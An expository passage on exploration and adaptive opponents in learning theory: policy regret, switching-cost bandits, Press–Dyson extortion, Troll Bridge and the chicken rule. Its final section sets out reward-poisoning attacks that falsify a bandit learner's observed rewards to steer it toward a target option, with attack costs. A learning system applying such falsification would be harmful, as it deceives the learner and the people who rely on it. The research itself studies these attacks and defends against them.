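Ordinary regret changes only the current action and keeps the real history, so the opponent still responds to what the learner actually did. Policy regret changes the whole history, as if the learner had taken action y from the start and the opponent had responded to that. Arora and colleagues write both in terms of losses instead of rewards.

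Suppose a learner facing Grim Trigger first defects in round 100 and defects in every round after that. The opponent defects from round 101 on, and defecting is the best reply, so these rounds add nothing to the learner's ordinary regret. Each of them adds 2 to its policy regret, because a learner that had always cooperated would still be getting 3.

Against tit-for-tat, ordinary regret ranks always defecting above always cooperating, even though cooperating earns more. A learner that always cooperates gets 3 a round, but its ordinary regret is 2 a round because defecting against a cooperating opponent would have given it 5. A learner that always defects gets 1 a round after the first and has no ordinary regret. For the exploring tit-for-tat pair, ordinary regret and policy regret both happen to be 0.75 a round, but ordinary regret compares the learner with one that defects, while policy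 regret compares it with one that cooperates. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games (2018)* concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

A learner does well in the long run if its policy regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee this against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that responds only to the learner's first action. Any learner has some action y that it takes first with probability p greater than zero. The opponent makes every later round as bad as possible if the first action was y, and as good as possible otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner therefore loses on average about pT more than it would have by always taking any one other action. Its ordinary regret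 is zero, because nothing it does after the first round makes any difference.

This result holds even without an exploration step, since a deterministic learner has p = 1 and loses in every round. A learner that chose its first action uniformly at random from ten options would lose only a tenth as much. The loss arises because the learner must act before it knows which mistakes are permanent.

### Exploring in blocks

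A learner can do much better against an opponent with bounded memory, whose response depends only on the learner's current action and previous m actions. Tit-for-tat has m = 1. Arora and colleagues take any learner with low ordinary regret, make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, and then give it the block's average reward as if it came from a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can be affected by the previous block's action. In the remaining rounds, the opponent responds as if the learner had always played the current action.

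The method corrects what the learner concludes about tit-for-tat. In a one-round trial, defecting appears to earn 5 points instead of 3. In a trial of 47 rounds, it earns 5 points once and 1 point in each of the remaining 46 rounds, an average of 1.09. A block of cooperation averages 2.94 even when it follows a block of defection. However, the learner loses 93 points in all from a block of defection, compared with 1 point from a single defection if it otherwise cooperates.

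If the original learner has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the version that plays in blocks is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original learner's regret, with each round lasting τ times as long. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Arora and colleagues apply the method to EXP3, a standard algorithm that draws its actions at random and gradually favors those that have done well. Its ordinary regret grows like √T, so the best block length grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret grows like T^(2/3).

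With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, their formula gives blocks of about 47 rounds. If the best and worst rewards in a round differ by 1, the main term of the bound is about 43,000, which allows an average loss of around 4% of the range. Over 1,000 rounds, the same calculation allows a loss of 43%, which is a weak guarantee. The bound does not apply to Grim Trigger, because that strategy has unlimited memory and the first block of defection ends cooperation permanently.

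Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could beat T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that none can by more than logarithmic factors. They consider a learner that loses an extra 1 whenever it changes its action, which is the same as facing an opponent that remembers one round. In their hardest case, the rewards of all the actions rise and fall together at random, and one action is always slightly better than the rest. The learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. If that reward rises, it can't tell whether it has found the better action or whether all the rewards have risen, so it learns about the difference mainly by switching.

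Over a million rounds, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the hardest gap between the actions is about 0.01. The learner would need around 10,000 switches to detect it, incurring 10,000 in penalties. If it stopped trying to detect the gap, it would lose 0.01 in most rounds, which adds up to about the same. A learner that saw the rewards of all the actions could detect the gap without switching, and its regret would grow only like √T. Dekel and colleagues also prove that some reward sequences make ordinary EXP3 switch in nearly a constant share of all rounds, so the switching penalties alone could cancel much of its reward.

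Thirteen years later, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate for switching fees and found that simple blocks are not quite optimal. Gan's learner switches up to four times at random points within a block and gives the most weight to the rewards just before and after a switch, because the general rise and fall of rewards affects comparisons between those rounds least. This divides the T^(2/3) rate by a factor of (log T)^(2/3) when the number of actions is fixed. The method suits problems where the switching fee is separate from the rewards. An opponent such as tit-for-tat changes the rewards just after a switch, so a learner facing it would want to ignore those rounds.

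### Opponents that respond to whole policies

In a Markov game, the two players' actions also change the state they face next, as in driving or bargaining. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to this setting. The learner plays a series of episodes, and the opponent chooses its policy for each one in response to the learner's policies so far, including the current one. The opponent is partly a predictor because it knows the learner's probabilities before the episode begins.

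Bounded memory is no longer enough to make learning practical. If the opponent can change how it responds from one episode to the next, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length. If its way of responding is fixed but otherwise arbitrary, the learner may have to try its policies more or less one by one. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million billion. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add the condition that the opponent is consistent and responds similarly to similar policies. The learner can then use what it finds out about one policy to learn about others, and can achieve policy regret that grows like √T.

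The √T rate is better than the T^(2/3) rate for switching costs because the conditions are easier. In the hardest case from Dekel and colleagues, the better action is hidden by rewards that keep drifting, whereas here the rules of the game and the opponent's way of responding stay the same. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extended the √T result to a wide class of problems with too many states to list individually.

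*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) covers games in which the players see only part of the state. The learner again holds one policy for a long stretch, called an epoch. It discards the first m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts, then collects data for a limited number of episodes. The limit starts at 2 and doubles each epoch, so at most about 20 epochs can run to full length within a million episodes. The learner chooses each policy optimistically, picking the one that does best under the most favorable model still consistent with the data. It ends an epoch early if new data contradict that model, because otherwise it could keep a bad policy for a constant fraction of the game. Arora also proves that the √T rate is the best possible and extends the method to opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically.

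The 2026 result assumes that the opponent's behavior varies smoothly with the learner's policy. This excludes Nozick's predictor and any other opponent that reacts sharply to the difference between no exploration and a tiny amount. A learner whose policy includes a little exploration will learn only how the opponent treats agents that explore, however long it holds that policy.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare the learner with strategies that can react, such as tit-for-tat, as well as with fixed actions. They show that a bound on memory can then fail to help even at m = 1, because a player can store information about the distant past in its own recent moves. They instead require the influence of past rounds on a player's probabilities to fade exponentially. Strict tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because the last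 move can change its probability of cooperating from 0 to 1. One of their efficient algorithms also needs the influence to be weak from the start. With two players, no difference in history may change the probability of a move by a factor of more than 8/7, so the guarantee covers only opponents that punish deviations mildly.

### Opponents that train the learner

Tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger follow fixed rules and gain nothing from the learner's ability to learn, but other opponents can profit from it. Some falsify the learner's rewards, and some buyers reject good offers so that a seller's algorithm will lower its prices. An extorter can profit from the learner's adaptation just by choosing its moves in the game.

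William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that such strategies exist for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of them, with the payoffs used above, cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extorter did, 7/26 after only the other player did, and 0 after both defected. Whatever the other player does, the extorter's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. A learner that always defects averages 1. If it explores and gradually learns that cooperating gives a higher payoff, it ends up always cooperating and averages 1.91, while the extorter averages 3.73.

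The learner in this example has no policy regret in the long run, since no fixed action does better against this opponent. Policy regret takes the opponent's rule as given, but the extorter chose its rule because the learner would adapt to it. A learner that refused to cooperate would hold both players to 1. An extorter that can also learn might then offer better terms.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested what happens when both sides can learn and extort. Their agents are small neural networks that play 100-round games. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent can change its behavior during a game in response to what has happened so far (in-context learning), and training adjusts the network itself between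 games.

In the main experiment, each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies drawn at random. Each strategy had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out during the game which kind of opponent it had. The experiment used two training methods, a standard one called A2C and a new one called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favors moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. With both methods, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they defected if they trained only against each other or were told at the start whom they were facing.

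To explain this, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by steering it towards cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

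The second step worked better with A2C. Its extorter had an average payoff of about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter and 1 for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, the victim gets at most 0.5 when the extorter gets 1.25. But the A2C extorter behaved irregularly and may have found weaknesses specific to the agent it trained against. In the third step, the A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

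The agents that knew their opponent's identity fit this explanation. They had nothing to find out during the game, so an opponent had little to gain by trying to teach them, and without that pressure they defected. Being open to extortion hurt an agent against an extorter, but it also allowed two learning agents to reach cooperation, which required both to be able to adapt. The frozen agent in the second step could change its moves within a game but could never learn to resist, and it continued to be exploited.

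## Troll Bridge: an environment that acts on the exploration step

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment about agents that reason about themselves. An agent can stay on its side of a stream and get 0.5, or cross a bridge and get 1. If the agent is crossing because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The troll responds to the reason for the move, unlike tit-for-tat, which responds only to the move and so treats accidental and deliberate defections the same way.

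*Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post by Alex Appel, uses these payoffs. The troll needs access to the program's internal workings or its random numbers to tell an exploratory crossing from a chosen one. The troll is more lenient than Nozick's predictor, since an agent that explores can still get the full payoff whenever it crosses by choice.

### How a learner gets stuck

Take an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that draws evenly between the two actions when it explores. If it rates crossing above staying, it crosses by choice in 90% of rounds and through exploration in another 5%. The chosen crossings pay 1 and the exploratory ones pay 0, so its estimate of crossing settles at 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. That is well above 0.5, so it keeps crossing. In the remaining 5% of rounds, exploration makes it stay, and its average payoff is

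0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925.

If the same learner rates staying higher, it crosses only when it explores, so the bridge blows up every time it crosses. It estimates the value of crossing at 0 and continues to stay, averaging 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. An agent that always crosses and never explores gets 1.

| Usual action | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | No exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.925 | 0.9925 | 1 |
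| Stay | 0.475 | 0.4975 | 0.5 |

Exploring less brings a learner closer to the full payoff of its usual action, but it never makes a learner that stays start crossing. At ε = 0.1, the learner that stays gets 0.525 less per round than an agent that always crosses. The explosions account for 0.025 of this and the false estimate for the other 0.5. The false estimate would remain if the designer now switched exploration off.

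A learner's habit depends on its starting estimate and early luck. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.6 for crossing, counts this as one past trial, and knows that staying pays 0.5. Its first crossing has about a 5% chance of being exploratory. If it is, the estimate drops to 0.3, and the learner never crosses by choice again. If the learner chose the first crossing, the estimate rises to 0.8, and an explosion on the next crossing lowers it only to 0.53.

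Each forced crossing of the bridge makes the bad estimate look better supported, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, where a single forced try of the ten began to correct a bad estimate.

### The chicken rule

Troll Bridge began as a problem for agents that choose by searching for proofs. These agents don't explore at random, but they need a substitute for random exploration. If an agent could prove that it would not take the ten-dollar bill, it could also prove anything about what would happen if it did. The chicken rule is meant to prevent this. Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take one of them. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

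Vladimir Nesov worked out the chicken rule, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies, and the oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. Under the rule, if the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action, which makes the proved statement false. If the agent's logic proves only true statements, the rule is therefore never triggered, and it only keeps the agent from proving in advance what it will do.

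Slepnev applies the chicken rule to Newcomb's problem. The agent can prove from the environment's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box yields $42. One box can't yield both amounts, so the agent could prove that it does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make it take one box, and the proved statement would be false. A sound logic therefore contains no proof of the $42 claim, and the agent takes one box and gets the million.

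In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) found that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable in a simple model. For each action, the model's agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it records whichever comes first. When a low payoff comes first, the agent may never take its best action. When the highest possible payoff comes first, an agent that proved it wouldn't take an action would record the highest payoff for that action, and so would take it. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best action.

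Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* replies that the agent could have a good reason to keep the rule, because without it the agent would lose its ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take.

*Troll Bridge*, an introduction to the problem that Demski posted in 2019, connects the chicken rule to random exploration through a series of small changes:

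1. If you can prove that you will not take an action, take it.
2. If you give an action probability zero, take it.
3. If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
4. Take each action at random with probability ε.

Logical-inductor agents usually follow the version with the ε threshold, which keeps them from predicting their own exploration. An outside source of randomness does this more directly.

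### The argument against crossing

In the proof-based version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, that is, if PA proves a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent logic could prove that it won't cross, and the chicken rule would then make it cross. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

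Sam Eisenstat gave the original example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with payoffs ten times those used here. The agent searches for a proof of "if I cross, I get 1," crosses if it finds one, and otherwise stays. This program has the chicken rule built in, because a proof that the agent doesn't cross would show that the condition "I cross" is false, and so would prove "if I cross, I get 1."

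Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0." The following argument uses only reasoning that PA can carry out:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 1. So PA proves that crossing pays 0 and also that crossing pays 1.
3. The payoff can't be both, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, and the program crosses when that happens. So PA proves that the agent does cross.
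5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
6. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove X itself.

PA therefore proves that crossing pays 0. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that crossing pays 1, and the agent stays.

Eisenstat also gives a shorter proof of this conclusion using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that crosses has proved that it will get 1, and therefore that the bridge will hold and PA is consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up.

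The chicken rule never fires in this story, and nobody sees an explosion. The agent still gets 0.5 when crossing would have paid 1.

### Agents that weigh the risk

*Troll Bridge* acknowledges that not crossing is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since such an agent can't prove that its logic is consistent. It is odder that the agent is *certain* the bridge would blow up. An agent that used probabilities ought to be able to treat crossing as a small risk with a large reward.

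Demski's probabilistic agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 for an explosion.

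Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields −10. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so it would prefer to stay. If it crossed anyway, it could only be because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem again, it follows that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10.

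The agent would stay even if the loss from an explosion were only a millionth of a point. With a loss that small, an agent that believed there was a 1% chance of an explosion would expect about 9.9 points from crossing. But this agent doesn't weigh the chances, because the proof has made it certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

In the version with random exploration, the agent plays repeatedly, and the troll acts on both exploration and inconsistency. *Troll Bridge* states, without giving the proof, that an agent built around a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the Löbian argument. An ordinary ε-greedy learner with the same record of safe crossings would keep crossing. Limited computing power doesn't reliably prevent the failure, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proof searches of bounded length, under extra assumptions.

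### A trader that keeps the agent crossing

Whether a logical-inductor agent must refuse to cross depends on how quickly its market must accept a proof. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, a budget rule scales down a trader's bets if they could lose more than the trader's budget in any outcome not yet ruled out by proof. Once a statement is proved, no remaining outcome makes it false, so traders can buy as many shares in it as they like without appearing to risk anything. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore bring in enough money to overwhelm every other bet, and the agent would not cross. The proof would thus make its own conclusion true, as the Löbian argument requires.

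A different budget rule breaks this connection by also limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell in one round, based on the trader's wealth. A proof then changes the price only as fast as the traders' funds allow, and a rich trader on the other side can resist the change.

The construction includes such a trader, the enforcer, which bets that crossing will succeed. Its shares pay $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, and nothing if the bridge blows up. The bets are void if the agent stays. The enforcer waits until the market values staying at close to 0.5, then buys whenever its shares cost less than 51 cents. By the time the price falls to 50.5 cents, it is ready to spend its whole starting budget. As long as its money lasts, this keeps the market's estimate of crossing at about 0.505 or higher, so the agent crosses in every round except when its exploration step makes it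 stay.

Other traders can push the price down only by selling shares to the enforcer for 51 cents or less. Since the agent now crosses by choice, most of those shares pay $1. With the earlier ε-greedy figures, a share would be worth about 95 cents on average, so the seller would lose about 44 cents on each one. The enforcer could run out of money before the sellers only through an unlucky run of exploratory crossings.

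In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader could hold down the price of a good action indefinitely because its bets were always void. The enforcer's bets are hardly ever void, so it loses money when it is wrong. If the bridge were unsafe for some other reason, the enforcer would keep paying about 51 cents for worthless shares until it went broke, and the agent would stop crossing. The enforcer helps the agent in much the same way that a high starting estimate helps an ε-greedy learner, and experience can still overturn its influence.

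The argument relies on the plausible but unproved claim that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game will very probably never become as rich as an opponent who started with far more money. Standard "gambler's ruin" results show only that such a gambler eventually goes broke. The argument also treats the market as completely uncertain about each payoff until the result arrives, treats pseudorandom exploration as truly random, and ignores small errors in how the market balances its trades.

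News of explosions must also not reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings, or the enforcer could run out of money while waiting for its winnings. An agent that sees each payoff right after the round meets this condition. Even with all these assumptions, the construction makes permanent crossing very likely, but not certain.

Under the new budget rule, the market also no longer meets the original definition of a logical inductor. Its prices approach proved values so slowly that a trader who places ever larger bets on proved statements can make unlimited profits. The theorems in the original paper still hold, because the traders in their proofs need only bets of limited size.

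Demski objects to this kind of solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). If the agent's beliefs follow proofs more closely, they become more accurate and harder to exploit, but the agent does worse at the bridge. Nothing in the theory of good belief explains why the agent should stop improving its beliefs at that point, so keeping them looser looks like an exception made to fit one problem. This is a fair objection to a trader designed to get across a bridge, though it doesn't show that the agent would do badly elsewhere.

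Demski would rather let the agent keep two estimates for each action. The first is what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the action, and must be consistent with what it has proved. It uses the second to choose, and learns it from what happens when it acts. The two should normally agree, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets it was bound to lose. But if the agent found a proof that crossing was disastrous, the second estimate could stay high. The agent would then cross by choice and the bridge would hold, so the Löbian argument would fail and the agent would never find the proof. Demski had not yet built an agent that works this way.

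Another way out is to weaken what the agent knows about its own reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops logics for agents that do not always know what they know. Such an agent could not rely on step 4, in which PA proves that it has a proof.

### Which exploration methods a troll can target

Appel argues that nearly every exploration method has its own version of Troll Bridge. The troll only has to recognize whatever leads the method to try actions that don't look best. For ε-greedy and similar rules, including those where ε decays over time, the troll has to recognize the random draw.

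Optimistic methods overestimate the value of actions that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose an agent has received an average reward of 0.3 from crossing in a few trials and adds a bonus of 0.4 because it has so little data. The total of 0.7 is higher than the 0.5 it expects from staying, so it crosses. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent would have stayed without the bonus. Each explosion lowers the average and each trial shrinks the bonus, so the agent gradually stops crossing.

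An agent can also estimate how much what it learns from an action will improve its later decisions, and add this value of information to the expected reward. If it expects a reward of 0.45 from crossing and values the information at 0.1, it crosses. A troll that acts whenever the value of information is above 0.05 can train the agent to stay.

Neither the bonus nor the value of information requires randomness, so a learner whose policy is deterministic, always taking the same action given the same history, could still be open to attack. Appel suspects that even a person could learn to avoid the bridge if the troll blew it up whenever they were thinking of trying something unusual to see what would happen.

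*Musings on Exploration* makes one exception, for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment, draws one hypothesis at random each round, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that this is still randomizing, so the troll could punish it. Appel replied that the problem depends on two separate reasons to cross, and that a Thompson sampler has only one procedure for choosing. But Appel conceded that a modified troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though its overall ranking puts staying first.

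For example, suppose a Thompson sampler believes that crossing either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to its always paying 1. Its expected payoff from crossing is 0.3, so it ranks staying first, but it still has a 30% chance of crossing each round. The original troll finds no exploration step and leaves the bridge alone, so the first crossing pays 1 and the agent crosses in every later round. The modified troll blows up the bridge on the first crossing, and the agent never crosses again. If the agent had started at 0.6, it would have ranked crossing first, and even the modified troll would have let it across.

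A similar test would catch a softmax agent, which sometimes takes an action it ranks below its top choice. The troll would have to know how the agent ranks its actions, but would no longer need to see its random draws. So every method is vulnerable to some troll. Each troll that Appel describes requires detailed knowledge of how a particular agent explores, and none of them defeats every method.

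### Is the problem unfair?

Appel concludes that Troll Bridge is "probably just an unfair environment" and a poor argument against exploration steps. Randomized trials are a powerful way to find out what an action causes, and the troll sabotages them. Appel argues that if an agent needs some assumption to perform well, nobody should expect it to perform well in an environment that violates that assumption. Appel still opposes exploration steps, mainly because an agent that explores forever will eventually do something irreversible.

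Demski largely agrees about ordinary reinforcement learners and proposes two conditions for a version of the problem that reveals a real fault. The agent should be unable to cross whatever it believed at the start, yet it should still be able, in some sense, to simply cross safely. The ε-greedy learner doesn't meet the first condition, because it does well if its initial estimate is high enough. If a harsher troll also punished every crossing not supported by a record of earlier successes, no learner could get a first success, so none could ever cross safely and the second condition would fail. Demski sees nothing wrong with how the learner reacts in either case, and compares it to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

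The learner's conclusion goes further than its evidence. After a hundred exploratory crossings, it has no data on what happens when it crosses by choice, but it uses a single estimate for both kinds of crossing. That simplification is reasonable in most environments, but it hurts the learner's performance here.

For agents that reason logically, the dispute is about whether they should follow the Löbian argument. Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* think they should. They argue that an agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which would mean that it was inconsistent. The agent is therefore right to expect an explosion if it crosses.

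Demski answers with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that bad players would bungle the rest of the sequence, so the move must be bad. The player is judging the move by the sort of player who would make it before looking at what it does. Eisenstat similarly objects that the argument goes backwards from the agent's crossing to the success of its proof search, although the search causes the crossing. Another commenter suggests that this inference is correct for an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding.

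When questioned, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect bad moves after one that looks bad, and that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sanely. The probabilistic agent is stronger evidence of a real fault. It could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish, but it refuses because of a proof that holds only because the agent would act on it.

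The argument also depends on details of the agent's program. In the proof-based version, if the program crosses by default when its search fails, crossing no longer implies that it found a proof, and the argument fails. Demski responds that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though Demski had not checked this variant in detail. Someone who already thinks the problem is unfair will see a troll that changes its rule to suit each agent as more evidence of unfairness. Demski's answer is that the rule should target reasons for crossing that supporters of the agent's own decision theory would call bad. But some supporters of proof-based reasoning don't accept that an inconsistent logic is a bad reason to cross. They think it makes sense for the agent to act as if its choice could affect whether PA is consistent.

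Removing the chicken rule would avoid this troll but bring back the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. *Troll Bridge* leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard to solve and that agents which reason about themselves will remain vulnerable to it.

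## Attackers who falsify the results of exploration

Unlike the troll, which causes a real explosion, other opponents leave the outcome of an exploratory action alone and change only what the learner observes. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers an ad but never clicks on it. The ad then appears unpopular, so the platform shows a competitor's ad instead.

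Researchers mostly study such attacks in the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options and sees only the reward from that option. Each option has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know. The gap between two options is the difference between their average rewards.

### Falsifying the exploratory rounds

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that alters the rewards a learner receives. In each round, the attacker sees which option the learner chose and the true reward, subtracts some amount, and passes on the rest. It aims to make the learner choose one target option in almost every round, and to keep the total it subtracts small. It knows neither the options' true average rewards nor the learner's exploration rate.

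Their attack on an ε-greedy learner leaves the target option's rewards unchanged. When the learner chooses another option, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to pull that option's recorded average below the target's, with a margin in case the target's later rewards are low. The target then has the highest average, so the learner chooses it in every round unless the exploration step selects another option. The attacker has to act again only in those exploratory rounds, because an unaltered reward would start to raise the lowered average. The attacker could also mislead the learner by raising the target's rewards, but it would then have to alter rewards in nearly every round.

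Jun and colleagues prove that this attack very probably works in every non-exploratory round, once the learner has tried each option. The attacker pays roughly the gap each time the learner explores an option that is better than the target. If the exploration rate fades like 1/t, as is often recommended, the learner explores each option about log T times, and the total cost grows like

(sum of the gaps) × log T,

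plus a smaller term, of order √(log T), for noise in the rewards.

Suppose there are two options, with average rewards of 0.8 for the better one and 0.3 for the attacker's target, and the learner explores with probability ε = 2/t in round t. Exploration picks the better option half the time, so the learner tries it with probability 1/t. Over a million rounds this adds up to about 14 tries, including the one at the start. The attacker lowers the reward by about 0.5 each time, for a total of about 7, plus a little to allow for noise. The learner loses nearly 500,000 in total reward.

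In a simulation by Jun and colleagues, the two options' average rewards differed by 0.1. The learner chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in 6 rounds without the attack. Each time the learner explored under attack, the falsified result gave it more evidence for a false estimate.

An attacker has to alter rewards more to fool a learner whose exploration never fades. With a constant ε of 0.1, the learner in the example would try the better option in 5% of rounds, and the attacker would have to alter rewards by a total of about 25,000 over a million rounds. The learner would still lose 475,000 in reward.

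### Learners that decide when to explore

The upper confidence bound (UCB) method is optimistic and has no exploration step. Its bonus for seldom-tried options rises slowly over time, so the learner eventually returns to an option that once looked bad. Jun and colleagues attacked UCB too. In a simulation of ten million rounds, the learner chose the worse option in all but two rounds when attacked, and in only 156 rounds when not.

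*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that steers the learner to a target option with less falsification than earlier attacks. Each time the learner tries a better option, the attacker pushes that option's record further below the target's, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of tries. The learner's exploration bonus grows only like √(log t), so each new gap takes much longer to overcome. Over T rounds, the learner returns only about log log T times, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of about √(log T). A similar attack on Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, requires about as much falsification.

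An attacker can't drive an ε-greedy learner away like this, because the exploration step draws options however bad they look. Zuo proves that the total change a successful attacker makes to the rewards must therefore grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are two options and ε = 2c/t in round t, for some constant c. If the attacker changes the rewards by no more than c × gap × (log T)/6 in total, then in a long enough game the learner chooses the better option in more than a quarter of all rounds with probability 0.8. By late in the game, exploration has tried the better option on the order of log T times, and the attacker must have lowered the reward by about the gap each time to keep the average down. For the two options above, this threshold is about 1.2, while the attack of Jun and colleagues changes the rewards by about 7 in total.

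Zuo's earlier version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than learners that randomize. The later result on Thompson sampling complicates this, since Thompson sampling also randomizes but almost never chooses an option with a very poor record. Attacking ε-greedy takes more falsification because the attacker can't influence when the learner explores.

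### A learner built for hostile rewards

Exp3, the randomizing learner that Arora and colleagues ran in blocks, keeps its ordinary regret low even if an adversary chooses all the rewards. Ma and Zhou (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that it is still vulnerable to falsified rewards. Their attacker reports the worst possible result for every option except the target, whose results it leaves alone.

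A test of this attack gave the learner, Exp3, two options: a target with a constant loss of 0.5 and another with no loss. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 98.5% of the time under attack and 1.5% of the time without it. The attacker's changes to the losses totaled about 14,500, or 1 for each time Exp3 tried the better option.

The attack works because Exp3's guarantee of low regret applies to the results that the learner sees, and in the falsified results the target is better by 0.5 a round. A learner with low regret on those results can't choose anything else very often, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. The attacker has to falsify even less when the learner's guarantee is stronger. The same attack works on any learner with low regret, even if the attacker doesn't know which one it faces.

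The attacker must change the results more if the target's true result is the worst possible in every round, because it must then also improve the target's results slightly. In a test of this case, changes totaling about 114,000 made Exp3 choose the target 92.4% of the time.

Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to withstand an attacker with a known budget. In the easier test, with assumed budgets of about 1,000, 16,000 and 251,000, ExpRb chose the target in 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of rounds, while the attacker used about 17,000, 103,000 and 368,000. The attacker exceeded the assumed budget each time, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee, but they show that it helps little if the designer's guess is too low.

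The following table compares how the cost of an attack grows with the number of rounds. The cost also depends on the gaps, the noise and the number of options.

| Learner | Growth of the attacker's cost | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(log T) | 3.7 |
| Thompson sampling | √(log T) | 3.7 |
| ε-greedy, ε fading like 1/t | log T | 13.8 |
| Exp3 (easier case) | √T | 1,000 |
| ε-greedy, constant ε | T | 1,000,000 |

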